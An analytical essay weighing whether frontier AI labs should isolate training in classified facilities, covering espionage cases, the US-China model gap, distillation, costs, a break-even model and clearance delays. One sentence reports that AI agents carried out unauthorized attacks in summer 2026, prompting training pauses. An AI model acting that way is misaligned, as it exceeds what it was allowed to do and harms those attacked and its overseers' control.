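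Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that an assistant energy secretary visited Cincinnati in October to promote the project. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for up to 17 data center buildings and asked residents for comments before reaching a final agreement with SB Energy. The county expected construction to begin before the end of the year.

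### Why a finished model is easier to move

OpenAI could carry o3 into Los Alamos because the model was already finished. Its weights fit in a few briefcases and do not change with use. Once the laboratory had installed the weights and the software to run them, its scientists could ask the model questions for months without anything else crossing the air gap. OpenAI could deliver a newer model if the laboratory wanted one.

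A team developing a new model has to keep moving code, data and results across the air gap, and it may need to consult colleagues who lack clearances. Unlike Los Alamos, which never has to let its copy leave, a company that wants to sell access over the internet has to move the finished weights out of the facility that was built to hold them.

The number of people who need clearances also differs. OpenAI needed some cleared researchers to advise the laboratories, while most of its staff carried on as before. To move its research into a classified facility, it would have to clear everyone who knew the important methods, or work without those people.

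These cases are better evidence that companies can do classified work without government ownership. OpenAI, Amazon and Northrop Grumman all work on classified systems and remain private companies. The government owns Los Alamos, but a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages it. The government sets the security rules in these arrangements because it owns the secrets and is usually the customer. In frontier training, the company owns the secrets and earns most of its money from customers other than the government, so officials would need some other way to make it accept the same rules.

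The planned CoreWeave and Leidos cloud could provide a more useful test of how much isolation slows research. An agency could train a medium-sized model there while a similar team did the same work on an ordinary cluster, then compare their progress. It could do this long before anyone had to decide whether to move a frontier lab.

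## The shared premise: can commercial labs keep out Chinese espionage?

Aschenbrenner, Gladstone AI, IFP and the SL5 Task Force disagree about who should run a secure AI facility, but they all assume that commercial labs cannot currently keep Chinese intelligence services out. If good ordinary security were enough, there would be little reason to move anyone into a SCIF.

The assumption is hard to check. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice. Companies that do notice have reasons to keep quiet, and intelligence agencies rarely publish what they know. The public evidence ranges from facts a jury accepted to guesses by anonymous sources.

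### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. Most of the detail comes from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out prosecutors' pretrial allegations.

Google already had many of the defenses a security consultant would recommend. It logged file transfers, restricted the most sensitive documents to employees who needed them, and limited network access for staff traveling in China. It also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, so that an alarm would go off if someone seemed to be in two places at once.

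Ding got around this by copying material from confidential files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he took more than 1,000 files. Less than a month after he started taking files, the head of a Chinese startup emailed him about a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding later founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. One of its documents described his experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

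Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the first 1,000 files. Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

On December 29 Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network history only then, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his flight.

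A jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. It deliberated for three hours (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). His lawyers had argued that the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

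On August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China match international levels of computing infrastructure. Chhabria ruled that this and the other evidence were not enough. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

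The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program that had backed Zhisuan. The law it used covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*), so the sanctions are not evidence that Beijing was behind this theft.

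The case is strong evidence that AI companies are vulnerable to their own staff. The theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to a description quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it worked for a year against one of the world's most capable technology companies. A trained spy would presumably do better, and would not promote a rival company on stage as the engineer did. But prosecutors failed to prove that the Chinese government was involved, which is the issue that matters most to advocates of isolation.

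Ding's files described Google's chips, its servers and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. This information is valuable to anyone building a training cluster, but it did not include model weights or recipes for training a better model.

An isolated network would have blocked his method, because a computer with no outside connection cannot reach a personal cloud account. Much cheaper measures might have worked too, such as blocking uploads to personal accounts from Google's most sensitive teams. Google already had the records that exposed him, and it found the files once it had a reason to look.

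### Intrusions at AI and cloud companies

In October 2026 OpenAI found a hidden recording device in its executive conference room. The company said an employee had planted it a few days earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026). The FBI arrested a Saudi engineer, and OpenAI fired him. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that people used the room for confidential talks about research, product plans and business opportunities.

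Prosecutors say the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Nothing in these allegations points to China. The engineer was also listed as a partner in a venture capital firm, so he might have had a commercial motive. But if prosecutors are right about the Saudi contacts, a country with much weaker intelligence services than China's got a microphone into the room where OpenAI's leaders discuss their plans.

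An air gap around the training cluster would have made no difference, because the recorder was in an office. SCIF rules and the SL5 draft restrict such devices, but only in the rooms they cover. To prevent this kind of theft, a lab would have to apply the rules wherever people discuss important methods, including the executive floor.

In 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

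Gladstone AI mentions the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft, which is the best confirmed example of Chinese state hackers defeating a major cloud provider. In 2023 the hackers used the key to forge logins and read email at 22 organizations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded the next year that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and still did not know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft has far more security staff than any AI startup. But being able to forge a login to an email service does not mean being able to copy several terabytes out of a training cluster.

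As of early December 2026, no government, company or court appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Weights have leaked without hacking, however. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers. A recipient ignored the terms, and within about a week the models were online for anyone to download.

### Anonymous testimony and the labs' own policies

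The claims that China has already stolen a great deal come mostly from anonymous sources. Gladstone AI's sources said so, and Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert thought that even a private crash program on security would probably fail. Former officials may know about cases they cannot discuss. But some of these sources may be the same people, or may be repeating one another, so outsiders cannot tell how many independent opinions there are. The testimony is a good reason to plan for theft, but it does not show how much theft has happened.

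The labs' published policies are more useful, because a company that wants customers and investors has little to gain from understating its security. A lab might understate it to avoid making a promise it could later break, but the limits the labs acknowledge roughly match what outside experts say.

Anthropic has been the most specific about which attackers it tries to stop. In May 2025 it introduced a security standard designed to protect its models against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees and state programs that go after many targets at once. The standard explicitly excludes states that target Anthropic in particular, for instance by using new hacking techniques or recruiting insiders. It also excludes the most sophisticated insiders. The standard would probably cover an ordinary thief like Ding, but it would not cover a Chinese operation to steal one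 particular model. Anthropic's later recommendation of roughly SL4 for the whole industry does not cover such an operation either.

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale. In the framework's 2025 versions, the company recommended SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. It did not recommend SL5 for any model. By RAND's definitions, a model protected only at SL2 would be exposed to cybercrime syndicates as well as foreign intelligence services.

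OpenAI takes a different approach in its April 2025 framework, which lists the kinds of controls it will use for high-risk models, such as layered defenses and restricted access, without naming the attackers they should stop. OpenAI said it would halt development of models in its most dangerous category until it had worked out what security they needed. This commitment could be stricter than its competitors' rules, but outsiders can't test the company's current defenses against it.

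None of the three companies promised to keep its weights from a leading state that makes stealing them a top priority. The labs and the advocates of isolation agree on this narrow point, but disagree about what should follow from it and how likely such an attack is.

### What the gap with Chinese models can reveal

Chinese models are close to American ones but still behind, which one might not expect if China could take American models whenever it liked. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking a Chinese model's score on a common index and finding the first day that a publicly available closed model, one whose weights are secret, reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

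The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had started selling access to the model on October 23, and counting from then would make the gap 52 days. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

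Public tests may also understate the gap, since developers can train their models on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. All these figures leave out the American labs' unreleased models. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true American lead is probably longer.

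American models are several months ahead of Chinese ones, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies are simply running stolen copies of the best American models. Moonshot has also published Kimi's weights, so American companies can compare them with their own, and none appears to have announced a match.

But a thief might keep the stolen model secret. An intelligence service could use it for its own hacking or analysis and never give it to a company, since a public release would expose the theft. It could also use the stolen model to generate training data for a Chinese one, which would help the Chinese model without making it identical. Or it might lack the chips to serve a large model to many customers.

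How strongly a gap between public American and Chinese models counts against theft depends on whether a thief would hide the stolen model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a 40 percent belief that China has steady access to the best American weights, and thinks that without such access there is a 90 percent chance that public Chinese models would trail by months. If she thinks a thief would usually hide the model, she might put the chance of seeing the same gap despite the theft at 70 percent. Seeing the gap should then lower her belief only to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.54), or 34 percent. If she thinks a thief would almost always use the model openly, she might put that chance at only 10 percent, and her belief should fall to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.54), or 7 percent.

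The gap is even less informative about theft of algorithmic secrets. Even if a Chinese company learned of a new method on the day an American lab discovered it, the company would still need to test the method, adapt it to its own chips and train a model. That could easily take three months, so one might expect a three-month gap with either prompt theft of methods or no theft at all.

The small gap could even be a reason for suspicion. If Chinese companies stay this close while training on clusters like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, they must be very good at finding methods themselves or be getting them from somewhere else.

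### Publication, hiring and distillation

Chinese companies can learn from American work without stealing it, because American researchers still publish papers and American companies release some models openly. The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places 177 days behind the closed frontier. A Chinese developer can download it and study its structure as closely as Amazon's own engineers can. Ergo cannot explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress, since it came out about four weeks after Kimi's weights and scored lower. But with open releases like Ergo, Chinese companies never have to start from far behind. They also learn from each other, because Chinese labs publish many of their own methods and weights.

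The remaining knowledge spreads through hiring. Ding broke the law by taking files, which prosecutors used to convict him. An engineer who returned to China with only his memory and ten years of experience could give a new employer much of the same head start, and prosecutors would have a much harder time proving theft. Some of what he knew would not be secret. Knowing which experiments failed, for example, can save a team months.

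The third route is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has promised to share intelligence about distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how a quiet two months for Chinese models in autumn 2026 seemed to support the theory that they depended on distillation, because the lull followed Anthropic's efforts to strengthen its defenses.

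Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. It credits its own changes to the model's architecture and training, including a hybrid form of attention, the part of a model that decides which earlier words matter most. 佘 argues that the release of K3.1 Pro after the new defenses were in place disproves the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on copying.

That argument seems right, but it disproves only an extreme claim. Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before the defenses improved, or found ways around them. A company can also invent a new architecture and then train it partly on a competitor's answers, so evidence of original engineering does not rule out distillation.

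An air gap around training would stop none of this. Papers are already public, engineers carry their knowledge home, and distillation requires only a customer's access to the finished model. Other parts of a classified program could help. Officials could review papers before publication, and the limits on leaving that Aschenbrenner proposes would make engineers harder to hire away.

### Weights and methods under ordinary and all-out espionage

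Ordinary espionage here means phishing, a bribed or disloyal employee, or the routine work of a state's hackers. Companies can probably protect their weights against most of it if they carry out measures that RAND and the labs have already described. The files are huge, few employees need to copy them, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a state taking them. The main risks, which can be fixed without a government facility, are neglect, like the flaws that a former OpenAI employee described to Gladstone AI, and partners who receive a copy and protect it badly.

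An all-out Chinese operation to steal a particular model would probably succeed against today's labs. This judgment rests on the labs' security policies, which don't extend to defending against such an attacker, and on Chinese hackers' breaches of a company as large as Microsoft, since no publicly known theft proves it. Isolation would help most against this kind of operation because it would remove remote connections and limit how much data could leave. The case for paying for isolation depends on whether China will attempt such a theft, and China would have a much stronger reason to if a lab's models could automate AI research.

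Algorithmic secrets are less safe, even from ordinary espionage. Ding needed little skill to take technical documents from Google, and a recorder like the one at OpenAI could collect secrets that nobody had written down. Companies can make such thefts harder by blocking personal accounts, checking meeting rooms and reading the logs they already keep. They could start on all three now at modest cost.

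Companies almost certainly can't keep every important method secret from an all-out Chinese espionage effort, and a guarded facility probably couldn't either. It would keep out hackers and hidden microphones, but a trusted researcher could still memorize a method and pass it on. Vetting researchers and limiting what each one can see would reduce that risk more than an air gap would.

Keeping a method secret also helps only until Chinese researchers find it themselves or learn it legally. Sealing the labs could extend the American lead considerably if theft is what keeps Chinese researchers within a few months of the frontier, but it would do much less if their progress comes mostly from their own research, publications and distillation. The public evidence fits either explanation, though the legal routes are much better documented than theft by the Chinese state.

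## What isolation would cost in money and research speed

Nobody appears to have published an itemized estimate of what classified-grade isolation would cost for frontier training. The proposals give a few round numbers, but most of these cover AI computing as a whole, which companies are already buying. Isolation would add construction and staff costs to that spending, slow research, and reduce revenue if customers could not use the isolated models.

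| Proposal | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Trillions of dollars | The whole expansion of AI computing |
| Congressional commission | None | The recommendation named no budget |
| Gladstone AI | Significantly more than $300 billion a year | A complete secure project |
| IFP | About $45,000 per H100 chip | An ordinary data center |
| Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars | Full-scale SL5 facilities |

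Nevo comes closest to giving a price for security, but provides no breakdown and does not say whether the sum includes chips. This matters because chips are so expensive. At IFP's price per chip, a cluster as powerful as Colossus 2, which matches roughly 1.2 million H100s, would cost about $54 billion without any special security. The true figure is lower because newer chips give more computing per dollar. Even so, tens of billions would buy only a cluster or two if chips are included, but could pay for several very secure buildings if they are not.

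Thiergart and colleagues do not include a chapter on costs in the draft SL5 standard.

### The size of a national project

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated what the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it had on earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo program was 0.8 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion.

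If the government pooled the private sector's chips, three years of spending near the Apollo level would, by one estimate, give the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, drawing 7.4 gigawatts. The project could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Power would be a minor expense, since gas plants with that capacity might cost $8 billion.

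Private spending has since overtaken these numbers. Longterm Wiki, a reference site and not a strong source, put the 2026 capital spending of six companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, at more than $700 billion. Epoch AI's later figure for AI investment is close to $1 trillion a year. An Apollo-sized budget would be about a third of what these companies spend, or less. OpenAI alone has leased about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, more than Berg and Ho's project would draw, although construction there will continue until 2032.

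A government that wanted the world's largest cluster would now have to take over private chips or spend far more than Apollo cost. But the added cost of security looks more affordable next to spending on this scale. As a hypothetical, if isolation added 10 percent to a $244 billion budget, it would cost about $24 billion a year, or around 3 percent of what the six companies spend. Berg and Ho did not specify the level of secrecy, so their analysis cannot be used to judge whether 10 percent is realistic.

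### Construction, staff and lost revenue

Secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones, especially if Gladstone AI is right that existing data centers cannot be retrofitted. How much more depends on security measures whose value experts dispute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five security levels, originally for model weights, to cover training methods. Some cybersecurity specialists consulted for the paper doubted that soundproofing and shielding against stray signals were worth the money.

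Delay may cost as much as construction. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion for each year that accreditation or inspections delayed it. A company could avoid much of this loss by planning security before construction, which is why the SL5 Task Force wants to start years ahead.

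Higher salaries would be a smaller problem than lost goodwill among staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and has to pay them 25 percent more to accept the restrictions. The raises would cost $250 million a year, half of Carnegie's figure for the loss from one small data center opening late. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban remote work on protected methods, restrict travel, provide living quarters on site, and bar anyone in one top compartment from all the others. Some researchers would refuse these conditions at any salary, and a lab cannot easily replace someone who has spent years learning which ideas fail.

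Lost revenue is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on which models the company isolates and what its competitors do. A company could isolate its newest model and keep selling the previous one. The loss might be small if competitors had to do the same, since customers would have no better model to switch to, but if competitors could keep selling their newest models, the company could lose much of its business within months. In early 2026, the highest annual AI revenue at a large technology company was about $60 billion. If a quarter of that depended on having the newest model, withholding it for six months would cost about $7.5 billion.

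If Thiergart and colleagues are right about where a model's value will come from, this cost will shrink as labs approach fully automated AI research. Until then, labs need customers' money to build their next clusters.

### How much slower the research would be

Isolation slows research in many small ways. *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, predicts that researchers would have to wait for approval to run experiments and use tools, and would lose time whenever a false alarm locked their workspace. They could not export large results, in case the data revealed something about the model's weights. They would also have fewer colleagues to consult and see fewer results from other teams. The author thinks the AI field strongly underestimates the combined effect but does not quantify it.

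AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety plans, likewise calls SL5 very costly, mainly because it would slow development. Its author relies on impressions from conversations with security people.

AI assistance complicates any estimate. At RAND's fourth level for methods, researchers could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside machines. A frontier lab could run its own assistant inside the isolated network, so the rule would hurt it less than it would a smaller company. But *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that a lab might not trust its newest model, which would help most, to work freely there.

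Measurements from classified work would be better evidence than any of these opinions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how much SCIF rules slow government projects as an open research question. Anthropic's roadmap does not give the result of the company's air-gap tests, and Livermore's transfer times cover only one step of a researcher's day.

A rough calculation shows how much lost working time might slow AI progress. Progress depends on computing as well as labor, so losing 10 percent of working time should slow it by less than 10 percent. AI Lab Watch guesses that making a company's staff ten times faster would speed up AI progress only about threefold. If progress grows as a fixed power of staff speed, the exponent is about 0.48, because 10^0.48 is about 3. Losing one hour of an eight-hour day would leave staff at 87.5 percent of normal speed and slow progress by about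 6 percent, because 0.875^0.48 is about 0.94. Losing two hours would slow progress by about 13 percent.

This estimate assumes that the chips stay busy while people wait. If the cluster sits idle until someone gives approval, the slowdown could be much larger. The estimate also extrapolates from a guess about very fast researchers to slightly slow ones. But 10 percent is a reasonable figure to test, and 30 percent would not be absurd for a badly run facility.

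### Aschenbrenner's 90 percent

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner also uses a figure of 10 percent, granting that a lab working that much slower for the sake of security might lose to its American competitors. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, the same problem as in the example of two companies that both skip security. He argues that the country is better off if every lab accepts the delay, because keeping 90 percent of American progress as a national advantage is "clearly better than retaining 0%", which would be the result if everything were stolen immediately.

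He also responds to people who would rather stay ahead by moving faster than by preventing theft. He argues that China might build larger clusters than the United States can, so it could win even if a stolen model only brought it level. And even if the United States stayed slightly ahead, a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two years would leave some.

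His argument would hold if the choice were between 90 percent and nothing, but theft is not certain without isolation, and isolation might not prevent it. His 10 percent is also an example, not a measurement. The size of the existing lead matters too, because a slowdown that is trivial for a country two years ahead could use up a lead of three months.

### A break-even calculation

A toy model combines these quantities. Suppose American labs lead by *L* months and would keep that lead without theft, but a theft would erase all of it. The chance of theft over *T* months is *p* without isolation and *q* with it. Isolation slows American research by a fraction *s* while Chinese labs continue at their usual pace, so it shortens the lead by *sT* months.

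Without isolation, the expected lead at the end is (1 − *p*)*L*. With isolation it is (1 − *q*)(*L* − *sT*). Isolation therefore pays if

(1 − *q*)(*L* − *sT*) > (1 − *p*)*L*

A 10 percent slowdown over 24 months would shorten the lead by 2.4 months. This example also assumes a 10 percent chance of theft despite isolation (*q*), roughly what Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert thought a government project could achieve. With a 12-month lead, isolation leaves an expected 0.9 × 9.6, or 8.64 months. That is 72 percent of 12, so isolation preserves more of the expected lead if the chance of theft without it is above 28 percent. With a three-month lead, isolation leaves an expected 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54 months, and the chance of theft without it would have to be above 82 percent.

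The next table gives the break-even chance of theft for other leads and slowdowns, with *q* still at 10 percent and *T* at 24 months.

| Slowdown | 12-month lead | 6-month lead | 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 28% | 46% |
| 10% | 28% | 46% | 82% |
| 20% | 46% | 82% | Never pays |

The answer depends heavily on how far ahead American labs are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Raschka's comparison of public models gives a lead of about three months. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default. His argument is much stronger with that lead than with the current one, because the break-even chance falls to 19 percent at 24 months.

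The chance of theft, *p*, is harder to estimate. If China had a 50 percent chance of mounting an all-out operation in those two years, and such an operation had a 90 percent chance of success, *p* would be 45 percent. At a 10 percent slowdown, isolation would then be well worth it with a 12-month lead, almost exactly break even with a six-month lead, and do harm with a three-month lead.

If a lab isolated itself for only the last six months before its models could automate research, a 10 percent slowdown would delay it by 0.6 months. Even with a three-month lead, the break-even chance would drop from 82 to 28 percent. This supports the SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare early and start isolation late. However, late isolation would help only if the theft that matters would otherwise happen within those six months, because it can't protect methods that have already been stolen.

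### What the model omits

The model's most serious omission is that it treats the American lead as fixed, when theft may be why the lead is so short. Correcting this would strengthen the case for isolation. Suppose that, without stolen methods, Chinese labs would advance at only 80 percent of full American speed. Isolated American labs working at 90 percent would then gain 2.4 months over two years instead of losing 2.4. A three-month lead would grow to 5.4 months, or an expected 4.9 months after allowing for a 10 percent chance that the weights are stolen. Isolation would be worthwhile even if there were no risk of weight theft. This gain would not occur if Chinese labs keep up through their own research and legal copying, and public evidence does not establish which is true.

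The case for isolation is weaker if thefts are partial, because a spy who took one method, or a model that was already six months old, would not erase the whole lead. If a typical theft removed only half of it, the break-even chance for a 12-month lead would rise from 28 to 48 percent, and a 10 percent slowdown would never be worthwhile for a three-month lead. Isolation could also fail more often than one time in ten, particularly for methods that researchers carry in their heads. If *q* were 40 percent and a theft again took everything, the break-even chance for a 12-month lead would be 52 percent.

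The model also counts only China's position in the race. A terrorist group that stole an AI model would not shorten the American lead, but it might use the model to kill people. Aschenbrenner also worries about Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that large states do not want stolen models to reach terrorists either, so keeping out weaker thieves is valuable even if Chinese intelligence still gets in. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to spend more on security. But SL3 should stop many of the weaker attackers while slowing research much less than full isolation would, so misuse is a weaker reason to go from SL3 to full isolation.

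Aschenbrenner wants the lead mainly as time to make AI safe, but isolation could make that time less productive. Much safety research consists of probing the newest model in many different ways, which requires the wide access that a secure facility would restrict. The Apollo researcher thinks safety work might slow down more than other work.

Some people would not count the slowdown as a cost. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Someone who agrees might welcome a secure facility partly because it is slow. The slowness would not help much if China refused to slow down too, and Lifland would then have the United States resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

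### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier Claude model, partly for security. The delay affected only pretraining, the long first stage of training, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

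The November delay followed earlier interruptions that year. After AI agents carried out unauthorized attacks in the summer, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in September. Unlike those pauses, the November delay was a precaution.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to mind the delay. One rise in the share price is little evidence of what isolation would cost, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay.

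Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, but Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments and finding better methods to use when the run begins.

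The two views differ on how much the security work must reduce the risk of theft to justify the delay. Suppose, for simplicity, that Anthropic's lead is the country's lead, that it lasts 90 days, and that there is a 50 percent chance of a theft that would erase it. If the delay shortens the lead by three days, it is worthwhile as long as the security work lowers that chance to about 48 percent. If the delay shortens the lead by the full 42 days, the work has to lower the chance to about 6 percent, which no lab is likely to manage in six weeks.

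Lifland's estimate suggests that stopping to secure a site before a major run would set research back only slightly. Working in isolation afterward could set it back more, because an air gap slows the everyday experiments that continued during Anthropic's delay. A 10 percent slowdown over two years would lose about 73 days, more than 20 times Lifland's figure. Lifland also estimated the effect of repeated waiting periods. Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept doing so while AI took over more of the work, he estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, several times the effect of the single six-week delay.

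Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. If the delay fell in a natural gap between runs, the company may have given up almost nothing for its extra security, and other labs could look for similar gaps.

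## Whether the government could secure and run such a project

Plans for a national project assume that the government can clear staff quickly, catch spies, guard large sites, hire people who understand AI, buy equipment fast and make sound decisions under pressure. Even labs that managed their own isolation would need the government's help with vetting and counterintelligence. The government's record is fairly good on guarding sites, mixed on catching spies, and poor on clearances and hiring.

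### How long a clearance takes

A lab working for the government would probably get clearances the way defense contractors do, through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). According to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with clearances, contractors' staff now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 for the paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

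Earlier in 2026 the Top Secret figure was 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). But DCSA was then counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so the later, higher figure does not show that the system has slowed down.

Clearances look faster across the government as a whole. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret ones, take an average of just under 150 days, about twice the target. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that this average includes a very large number of military recruits. A researcher with foreign relatives and coauthors would probably take longer to clear than a recruit just out of school.

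None of these figures is very reliable. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, according to the trade blog post *What DCSA Actually Does*.

A Top Secret clearance is not enough to enter a SCIF, because access to SCI is a further step. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, a committee of officials and contractors, an industry member complained that problems with SCI nominations had lasted more than a year (NISPPAC 2026).

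Agencies can let someone start work sooner by making a preliminary determination after a few quick checks, while the full investigation continues. For high-risk jobs this takes about 24 days, and roughly 80 percent of workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A preliminary determination does not normally give access to the most closely held secrets. A president could also move a few hundred researchers to the front of the queue, which might help a lot if most of the 126 days for a decision are spent waiting.

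### Foreign researchers

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. The Limited Access Authorization that Gladstone AI would expand lets some non-citizens see classified material, but under current rules only up to the Secret level.

Nobody has published the share of foreign nationals at any frontier lab. The closest figure, which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* takes from CSET, is that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them have since become citizens, and some were Americans who had studied abroad, so the share who could not get a clearance must be lower, though how much lower is unknown. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence lab in June 2025 were immigrants,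 and that seven were born in China.

### How many of 1,000 researchers could start within six months

Suppose the government asked 1,000 frontier researchers, none already cleared, to move into a classified facility. The number who could start within six months depends on how many are citizens, accept the conditions, pass the investigation and get a decision in time. All the percentages below are assumptions. The middle case assumes that 30 percent of decisions arrive within six months, since the average decision takes eight. The high case assumes faster decisions, closer to the government-wide figures.

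| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Willing to accept the conditions | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Pass the investigation | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Get a decision within six months | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| **Fully cleared within six months** | **32** | **114** | **370** |
| Able to start if a preliminary check is enough for 80% | 130 | 304 | 494 |
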